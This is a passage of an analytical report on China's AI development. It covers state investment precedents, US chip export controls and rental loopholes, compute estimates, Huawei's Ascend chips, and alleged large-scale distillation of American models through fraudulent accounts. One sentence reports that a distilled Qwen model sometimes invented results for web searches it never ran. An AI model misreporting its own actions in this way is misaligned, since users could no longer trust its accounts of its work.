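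China's effort to make advanced processors falls between the Soviet and Korean cases. The Big Fund has invested in chip companies since 2014. A factory project in Wuhan with a planned budget of 128 billion yuan collapsed in 2020 without making a commercial chip. Investigators later detained several people who had run the Big Fund. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, nevertheless reached the 7-nanometre generation without the most advanced lithography machines around 2022, about four years after TSMC of Taiwan.

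Critics of state investment often cite the waste. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* argues that they overlook Beijing's recent shift to what it calls "platform state capitalism", a new strategy for managing its many innovative companies. Even if better management could prevent another failure like the one in Wuhan, China would still need a source of lithography machines.

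### Japan's two computer projects

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry organised two large research projects within a few years of each other. The first ran from 1976 to 1980 and brought together five competing companies to develop ways of making denser memory chips. Everyone expected IBM to produce such chips, so the direction was fairly clear. The government paid about 40% of the cost, and by the mid-1980s Japanese companies were selling most of the world's memory chips.

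The Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was meant to make Japan the leader in computing, not just help it catch up. Researchers on loan from the big computer companies were to build machines that could reason, using a style of programming based on formal logic and special hardware with many processors working at once. Japan's trade ministry spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on the project over ten years. The researchers built working machines, but few people had a use for them. Ordinary processors had become much faster, logic programming had not led to general reasoning, and the ministry ended up giving the software away.

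The same ministry, using many of the same companies, succeeded with a known target and failed with an unknown one. This suggests that state backing works better when the target is known, but two projects are weak evidence, and the memory companies might well have succeeded without help. Branstetter and colleagues cite Richard Beason and David Weinstein, who found no relationship between government support and productivity growth across Japanese industries. Much of the money had gone to weak industries with good political connections.

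### Why some succeeded

| Case | Target | Competing domestic firms | Main market | Foreign tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean memory chips | Known | Three | Exports | Available | World leader |
| Chinese solar panels | Known | Many | Exports at first | Available | World leader |
| Chinese electric cars | Largely known | Many | Domestic at first | Available | World's largest producer |
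| Soviet IBM-compatible computers | Known | None | Soviet bloc | Restricted | Lag did not shrink |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Unknown | Firms cooperated | Almost none | Available | Prototypes |
| Chinese advanced processors | Known | Few | Mostly domestic | Restricted | Years behind |

Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, particularly as the successful ones had several at once. They do show that a known target is not enough, since the Soviet computer effort had one and still did poorly. Electric cars show that exports are not essential at first if the domestic market is large and competitive.

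Exports help partly because officials can use them to judge which companies deserve support. A ministry can overrate a favoured firm's chips, but foreign customers have no reason to do so. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, note that the East Asian governments usually considered successful often made support conditional on performance. Latin American governments, which had worse results, had no way to withdraw support from companies that failed.

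Access to foreign tools is harder to replace. IDE-JETRO, a Japanese research institute, treats buying foreign equipment and hiring foreign talent as two parts of the same way of learning. Export controls can block many equipment purchases but do much less to prevent hiring. Tencent, for example, hired a researcher from OpenAI.

Chinese AI labs resemble the country's electric-car makers in having a visible target, many domestic rivals and a large home market, and their open models have many foreign users. They are more like its chipmakers, though, in their limited access to tools. These precedents suggest that the labs can follow the leaders well, but that the supply of chips will limit how closely.

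### What happened to Chinese AI firms that got state help

Case histories cannot show what a company would have done without state help. Economists try to estimate this by comparing similar companies that received different kinds or amounts of help.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), the most convincing study of Chinese AI, identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. Facial recognition needs many pictures of faces, which police forces have. A firm that works for the police can train its software on those pictures and then sell related products to shops.

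Firms that win police contracts may be better firms to begin with, so Beraja and colleagues compared winners with one another. They called a firm's first contract "data-rich" if the police force's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise. They then measured how each firm's software output changed after the contract. A data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products over three years than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2% on the level before the contract. Firms also produced 2.9 more products for government, so their police work did not crowd out their commercial work.

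The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes a causal reading plausible. Beraja and colleagues also found that money, reputation and local political connections could not explain the result. Still, police forces with many cameras might differ from others in some way that nobody measured, and the number of products is a weak measure of their quality.

The result applies only partly to AGI. The government had data that facial recognition firms could not easily get elsewhere, whereas language models learn mostly from text and code that private labs can collect themselves. For those labs, the equivalent resource the state could provide would probably be scarce computing power.

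State investment has a less certain record. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the holdings of 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds and found that $184 billion had reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $19 million per firm, which would cover very little of the cost of a frontier training run. They also defined AI broadly, by keywords such as "big data" and "automation" in company registrations, so many of these firms were never trying to build large models.

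Private funds picked firms that had already produced about three times as much software as the government-backed firms. The government-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their output by about 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately funded firms still produced more in total. A firm that starts small can have a higher growth rate while adding fewer products. For example, a firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to twelve grows by 300% but adds nearly twice as many products.

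Of the firms that received both government and private investment, 71% got the government money first. Private investors may have followed because officials had picked good companies, or because official backing made a company a safer investment whatever its quality. Beraja and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and say that more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justified the cost.

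Studies of cities' compute vouchers are scarcer still. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that the vouchers typically cover 30% to 60% of a company's computing bill and that cities try to outbid one another. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These sums could help a start-up adapt an existing model but are far too small to pay for a new frontier model. Because cities introduced vouchers at different times, economists could compare firms in cities that started early with firms in cities that started later, as long as the cities with the most promising firms did not all start first.

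### What subsidies did in other industries

Branstetter and colleagues looked at companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, excluding finance, from 2007 to 2018. Direct government payments to listed companies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year over that time. For each industry they estimated

ln(sales) = *α* + *β* ln(workers) + *γ* ln(assets) + *δ* ln(materials) + *ε*,

and treated *ε*, the sales that a firm's inputs do not explain, as its productivity. Subsidies tended to go to larger and less productive firms, whose productivity then fell slightly. Even payments labelled as support for research and innovation had no detectable effect on productivity, or on how much the firms spent on research. Some firms hired brokers to find subsidies for them, in return for a share of the money.

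Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis "largely descriptive". A government might give money to firms it expects to struggle, in which case productivity would have fallen anyway. They also had data only on cash payments to listed companies, which tend to be older and larger. Their results are good reason to doubt that subsidies make established companies more efficient, but they are much weaker evidence about a start-up such as Moonshot.

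Studies of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms, have reached different conclusions depending on their method. One team matched firms that received grants with similar firms that did not, and found that the grants led to more patents and exports. Another used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no effect on patents or survival. The second comparison is more credible because firms just either side of the cut-off are probably alike even in ways that researchers cannot observe.

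The Chinese government did not publish its shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues estimated them. They built a model of how shipyards decide to open, invest, produce and close, fitted it to data from 1998 to 2014, and inferred the subsidies from changes in Chinese yards' costs. Their estimate came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), of which 431 billion went to helping new yards open. They also simulated the industry without the support.

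The support raised China's share of the world shipbuilding market by more than 40%, and about 70% of the expansion came at the expense of Japan and South Korea. It was a poor investment by ordinary standards, because each 100 yuan of subsidy raised Chinese shipyards' lifetime profits by only 18 yuan. Payments to new yards had the worst returns because they attracted small, inefficient firms, while support for production and investment at established yards brought in more extra revenue than it cost. Returns improved after the government limited support to a list of approved yards, although the list favoured state-owned companies over more efficient ones.

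These causal estimates depend on the model being right about how shipyards behave. If it is, a government that cares about market share can gain it while wasting most of the money it spends. Beijing might accept a similar trade-off in AI. The danger would be cities paying too many labs to start up, each with too few chips, which is close to what Liang Wenfeng complained about.

### Paying for discoveries

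A government that pays companies to reach a known technical level can write the target into the contract. Korean officials knew what a 4-megabit chip was and could tell whether Samsung had made one. Officials can't specify a method that lets models learn continually in the same way, because nobody yet knows what it would look like. If such a project fails, they also can't easily tell whether the researchers were incompetent or tried a reasonable idea that did not work.

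Chinese writers often call inventing something new going "from 0 to 1" and developing what already exists going "from 1 to 10". Huang (2025), in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, puts China's path in AI in the "1 to 10" group. There is a similar worry in South Korea, where a column in Money Today (2026) complains that schools and employers still reward people for reproducing proven methods, which prepares them poorly for fields such as AI where nobody has the answers yet.

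Most of the evidence above is about the first kind of work. Barwick and colleagues measured ships, and the products that Beraja and colleagues counted were new to the firm that made them but not necessarily to the world. *Picking winners in China*, which comes a little closer, found that subsidies promoted innovation in China's higher-technology industries but made the firms perform worse economically. It expresses doubt that later breakthroughs would make up for the loss.

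Governments have paid for important discoveries. American public money supported the research behind the internet, but the United States was already a scientific leader and funded many competing ideas. The economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy start-ups that narrowly won or missed government research grants, and found that early grants led to more patents and private investment, especially for young firms. The Fifth Generation project committed a decade and most of its money to one approach, so it is better evidence against concentrating funding in this way than against state funding of research in general.

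Catching up with existing technology can also prepare a company to make discoveries later. LONGi and Huawei both learned from foreign companies before producing leading technology of their own, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect of firms that do their own research. Each took well over a decade. DeepSeek produced R1 less than two years after its founding, without state investment.

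## Whether a shortage of advanced chips holds China back

DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which the American company Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Washington stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023 and has since restricted much more. Yet the best Chinese models have mostly stayed four to eight months behind. This could be because chips matter less than Washington assumes, or because Chinese labs have been getting more of them than it intended. Both explanations have some truth, but the evidence from 2026 is stronger for the second.

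### What makes a chip advanced

An AI chip does arithmetic, reads numbers from its memory and exchanges results with other chips. Any of these can limit its speed, depending on the job.

The speed of training depends largely on how fast the chips do arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. With chips half as fast, a lab needs twice as many or twice the time to train the same model.

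Memory matters most when a model answers users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, a chip that reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second can read them all 48 times a second. One user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. The memory also has to be large enough to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters alone would fill 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

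The links between chips matter because a large training run is split across thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results. If they calculate for a second and then spend half a second exchanging data, a third of their time is wasted. Ten thousand chips in one building are therefore far more useful for training than the same chips spread across a hundred towns. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, pretraining a large general model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end chips, while much smaller centres can run finished models. Each experiment usually needs fewer chips, but a lab runs so many experiments that a shortage limits how many ideas it can test.

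Nvidia and Huawei publish these approximate specifications:

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations a second | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 4.0 | 2,000 |

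### Export controls from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department issued its first broad export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. A chip needed a licence only if its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips both exceeded set limits. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling China chips that computed just as fast, including the H800.

A year later Commerce dropped its test for the speed of links between chips, and the H800 needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, making it poor for training models but good for serving users. In December 2024 Commerce restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Chinese chipmakers needed this memory for their own designs.

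The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports to China. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for chips it could no longer sell. That summer the administration agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts", but this understates the inconsistency of a policy that allowed the H200 eight months after restricting the H20.

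### Beijing's limits on imports

By the time Washington relaxed its rules, Beijing had begun to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20. Nvidia denied building any into the chip. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Asia Times found in 2026 that no H200s had yet been delivered.

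So part of the shortage is Beijing's choice rather than a result of American controls. This complicates the argument, popular at Nvidia, that selling chips to China would keep Chinese companies from developing their own. Beijing wants them to develop their own anyway, and can block the imports that would make this unnecessary.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and running its programs there over the internet. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, through partners abroad. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), The Information found that such chips were decisive for Kimi K3. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation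 at risk* (Yu, 2026) also describes allegations that Moonshot had access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing K3.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, is trying to end this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

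"Significant" means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is about 15,800 points. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

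The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so a lab could not get around the limit by training one large model on a few hundred rented chips in each of several places. It could still use separate small sites to serve users and run experiments.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies to chips that an operator bought earlier and now wants to offer to Chinese customers. The legality of the old rental arrangements is in dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about them "contestable".

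The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The Commerce Department considers these countries more likely than most to let chips pass to others. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories.

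This is still less than a ban, because officials will decide on licences case by case and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A customer could use the same chips to train a language model later that day, so data centre operators would have to monitor what their customers are doing.

### How much compute each country has

Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a White House report that gives the United States 74% of the world's compute. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite CAICT figures that put China ahead, with 39% of "intelligent computing" capacity to the United States' 31%. Both sets of figures are supposed to describe computing power for AI.

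Adding up known clusters gives a similar American figure. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* added up the 482 clusters in an Epoch AI database that had a known location and speed, and calculated shares of 77.6% for the United States and 10.8% for China. This method misses unreported clusters, and Chinese companies have good reason to keep theirs secret, so China's real share may be higher.

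CAICT seems to count a much wider range of machines. An early edition of its index, *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, estimated general-purpose computing power from servers. If CAICT treats AI servers the same way, it counts old, slow and idle machines as well as the large clusters that can train a frontier model. It admits that use varies greatly between AI computing centres, and says that those built by local governments and state-owned companies in particular could be more useful.

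In other official figures, the National Data Administration ranked China second in the world in intelligent computing power, with 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from China's trade promotion council, CCPIT. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. If officials counted 16-bit operations, this would equal about 1.6 million H100s, since each H100 can do about one petaflop at that precision.

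CAICT's percentages would then give the United States the equivalent of about 1.3 million chips, which is hard to believe. Four American companies spent about $400 billion on capital projects and equipment in 2025. If only half of that went on AI servers, at $50,000 per chip, they bought 4 million chips in that year alone. CAICT's ratio may once have been right for some broad category of machine, but it can't describe the compute available for frontier AI at the end of 2025.

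Counting chips by owner gives a similar result to counting them by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same database to put China's share at around 11%, measured by the electricity the chips draw. This probably overstates China's share of computing power, since less advanced chips use more electricity for the same work.

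| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, cited by Osmonbekov | World compute | 74% | – |
| Visuals for Humans | Known clusters, by location | 77.6% | 10.8% |
| Europe 2031 | AI chips, by power draw | – | About 11% |
| CAICT, cited by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing" capacity | 31% | 39% |

The best guess from these estimates is that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, somewhat below the range of ten to a hundred times that Lin Junyang gave in January. But none of these totals measures what Chinese labs can use. A rented cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and may count as American by ownership, even if Moonshot uses all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is more useful because it estimates each developer's capacity, although it began with only five.

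### Huawei's chips and the 8,192-chip system

If rented chips become harder to get, Chinese labs will depend more on domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Engineers in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that these were about two generations behind the best foreign chips, and one described them as "less than H100". According to its specifications, the newest Ascend can do about half as many calculations per second as an H100, though its memory and links compare better.

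Huawei tries to make up for its slower chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 system joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in 160 cabinets so that they work almost like a single computer. According to Huawei's specifications, a full system can do as much arithmetic as roughly 4,100 H100s. If its chips ran as close to their maximum speed as Nvidia's usually do, the system would take almost two years to do 10²⁶ operations. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about two dozen systems, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips that were probably faster than H100s.

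Even so, a Chinese company with six of these systems could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months, which is more computation than Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. Connecting chips does much less to reduce the cost of answering users, because each answer takes the same work from the same inefficient chips. Huawei showed the system in July 2026 but did not plan to have the full version ready until the last quarter of the year, so outsiders have had little chance to see how reliable it is.

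Making enough chips may be harder than designing a system to connect them. The most advanced factories print circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands does not allow it to sell them to China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, therefore has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines. Each pass adds time and another chance of error. If 40% of the chips on a wafer work instead of 80%, the factory needs twice as many wafers for the same output.

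Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that a usable Chinese EUV machine was about five years away. The US Congress projects that China will make a chip equal to the H200 in 2028, four years after Nvidia began shipping it. SMIC will probably expand its advanced production in Shanghai before then, with the government helping to decide which chip designers get the capacity.

A processor is also of little use for AI without fast memory. Since the controls of December 2024, Huawei has had to rely on stockpiles and Chinese memory. The memory maker CXMT is using money from its stock market listing to expand, including in high-bandwidth memory. The scarcer of the two components, processors or memory, will limit the number of complete chips.

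### The work of changing chips

Nearly all AI researchers learned to work with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A lab that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite the code that controls the chip directly, check that the model still learns in the same way, and find the causes of faults that no one has seen before. A lab that uses several kinds of chip has even more of this work to do. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists three growing constraints on the industry: the mixture of chip types across regions, slow networks, and a mismatch between supply and demand.

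Chinese labs have shown that Chinese chips can train a good large model. Z.ai trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, and Meituan used only Chinese chips for LongCat 2.0, which became popular with developers. This does not establish that Chinese chips can train a frontier model on time. Developers choose models partly on price, so LongCat's popularity is weak evidence that it matches frontier models, and Meituan could have reached the same result sooner with Nvidia chips.

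Companies that have a choice still prefer Nvidia. Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move to Huawei hardware gradually, starting with serving users and smaller training jobs. He thinks they will move their main pretraining only if the Atlas 950 proves reliable or Nvidia chips become too hard to get. The November rule makes the second condition much more likely.

### Electricity

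China has a clear advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds far more new capacity each year. Data centres in the United States have sometimes waited years for a grid connection. In June 2026, federal regulators approved orders that aim to get connection requests processed in 90 days, according to Bloomberg's *US Acts to Speed Up Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026).

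Cheap and plentiful power makes inefficient chips less of a problem. Suppose a Chinese data centre needs two gigawatts to do the work that an American data centre does with one. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the extra gigawatt costs about $520 million a year, which is little compared with the price of the site. It also uses less than 0.1% of the electricity China generates.

But electricity is useful only if a company has chips to run. For now China is short of chips and the United States is short of power in some places, so the American power shortage would have to become much worse to offset China's chip shortage. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of AI compute will rise to only about 15% by 2031, even when compute is measured by electricity.

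### The delays of November 2026

On 26 November Reuters reported that the shortage was starting to affect release dates. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

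These are the most direct signs so far that the controls slow Chinese labs down, but they are weaker than the headlines suggested. They come from unnamed people, and companies that want licences have a reason to stress how much the rule hurts them. The rule is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai's first delay, because it took effect only eleven days before the end of the month in which the model was due. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. Moonshot's figure of twelve months applies to a complete loss of access, which has not happened.

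Moonshot is also trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Because the rule applies worldwide, Moonshot would still need to get licences or stay below the limit in Europe. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

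Demand also seems to have fallen. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer chip than the B200, fell 7% in the weeks after the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. One would expect both if Chinese customers were leaving, though other things could have moved the price.

A longer gap between releases would matter even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, because a lab's best model falls further behind every month until the next one appears. If the gap grew from six months to twelve, the average age of the lab's best model would rise from three months to six. This would add three months to the lab's average lag and six months to its lag just before a release. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole if several labs released models at different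 times.

### Whether the controls slow China or strengthen it

Supporters of the controls think the two-generation gap in chips and the time spent adapting software are what Washington wanted. A year of delay may also help the United States more now than it did before, because American labs are using AI to speed up their research.

Critics of the controls argue that the American lead has shrunk under them. Some experts put it at three years or more in October 2022, and by July 2026 it seemed to be down to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). "Weeks" was an underestimate, since most tests showed a lag of several months, but the lead certainly did not grow. Critics also argue that scarcity forced Chinese labs to find more efficient designs. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says that American labs with plenty of compute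 had at first just used more of it.

Jin and colleagues looked for such a response among programmers. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers made more copies of open language-model code to work on, about 14 extra a week for every 100 projects, compared with about one for American developers. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that use less computing power. The timing fits the critics' theory, but Chinese developers might have done the same without controls, because open models were improving quickly over the same years and companies everywhere wanted cheaper AI.

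The shrinking lead is not a fair test of the controls either. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips that had been legal to buy, and Moonshot apparently relied on rented ones for K3, so neither lab has shown that it can keep up without Nvidia chips. Efficiency does not remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, because an efficient lab would do better still with more.

The critics have a better argument about the long term. Washington can reverse a control at any time, as it did with the H20, but a successful workaround tends to be permanent. Every Chinese lab that has to rewrite its software for Ascend makes the next lab's move easier and gives Huawei another customer. But Beijing's own import limits also push labs toward domestic chips, so it is uncertain how much of this shift Washington could prevent by selling more chips.

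Some Chinese labs told Graylin that the controls also make AI less safe, because a lab short of compute will cut back on testing. That is plausible, but the same labs generally saw safety as a matter of complying with rules, so it is unclear how many extra chips they would use for testing.

Graylin judges that the controls measurably hurt Chinese labs, which have not fully got around them at the frontier, but that further tightening will achieve less because the labs have learned to adapt. The evidence that the controls are working is strong. Expecting less from further tightening was reasonable in July, when the labs' most important adaptation was renting chips abroad. If the November rule stops them from doing that, tightening may still achieve a good deal.

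### What to look for in 2027

Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so on Moonshot's usual schedule K4 is due around January. A release by February would reveal little about the new rule's effect, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before the licensing deadline. The model after K4 would be a better test. But if Commerce grants most of the licences, even that model would not show whether Moonshot can manage without American chips.

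A late release would be ambiguous too, because American labs are making distillation harder at the same time. Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot would help, since safeguards against distillation affect them alike but Moonshot depends more on computing power abroad. If Moonshot's releases slip much more than Z.ai's, chips are probably the reason. If both slip by about the same amount, the safeguards are the more likely cause, or Chinese chips are delaying Z.ai as much as the rule is delaying Moonshot.

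The best measure of chip output is the number of complete chips with memory attached, multiplied by what each can do. Announcements of new factory capacity are much weaker evidence. Chinese output would have to grow quickly just to keep the gap from widening. If American labs triple their compute in 2027 and Chinese labs can only double theirs, a sevenfold gap will grow to more than tenfold. If a lab that could still get Nvidia chips chose to pretrain its flagship model on Ascend chips, and the model came out on time, that would be strong evidence for the critics.

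## How much Chinese labs owe to American models

Chinese labs that cannot get enough American chips can still learn from the models that American labs train on those chips. They do this by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

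### How one model learns from another

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions and filters the answers, keeping those that are correct or that show the behaviour it wants. It then trains the student to reproduce them. For a question *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

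*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the same exercise as pretraining, except that another model wrote the text. The developer never sees the teacher's parameters or the methods that produced them.

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes the process unusually openly. The team started with answers that o1, OpenAI's first family of reasoning models, had given to mathematical problems. They picked about 5,000 good answers in which the model had reconsidered its own steps, and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them into Chinese. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in the two languages.

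| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|
| Planning questions, first set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Planning questions, second set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false claims in a question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Facts, in English | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Facts, in Chinese, first set | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| Facts, in Chinese, second set | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, the test with the largest change | 92.0 | 86.5 |

Qwen learned to plan more carefully and question doubtful assumptions, even though all its examples were about mathematics. It did not learn new facts, and it sometimes made up results for web searches it had never run. The planning scores are the least certain, because they are based on three experts' marks for answers to only 100 questions.

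Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for mathematics, which solved 13 of 30 problems from a 2024 American contest. They reported that it had surpassed an early version of o1, which had solved 12, but a difference of one problem could easily be due to chance. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also points out that the model had learned from o1-mini, which solved 21, not from the early version of o1.

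Distillation works best for skills that a few thousand examples can demonstrate, such as breaking a task into steps or using a software tool. It is much worse at passing on broad knowledge, which a model gets from the trillions of tokens in pretraining. A lab still has to build a strong model of its own before it can gain much from another model's answers.

### What American companies and agencies allege

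Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people with apparent links to the company taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation of their models. Google described one case involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek, and said the labs had used fraudulent accounts. The labs mostly wanted help with coding, reasoning and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a lab can use such grades to score its own model during reinforcement learning.

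The White House took up the complaint in April and accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other countries about models distilled from American ones, according to GMA Network.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as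 Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The agencies also said the campaigns had probably taken place "with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they gave no direct evidence for this. It is also a much weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns.

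Large-scale distillation very likely took place, since several American companies reported it separately and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. The public evidence is weaker for the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because the company supports export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. It is also one of the few organisations with the records needed to judge.

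According to SecureWorld, the agencies say Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the release dates limit how much this distillation could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. Fable's answers could have improved K3 in the last weeks of its training, but Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining of such a large model before Fable was released.

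### The Chinese replies and the Reuters review

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and "open cooperation", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). She did not address the evidence about particular companies.

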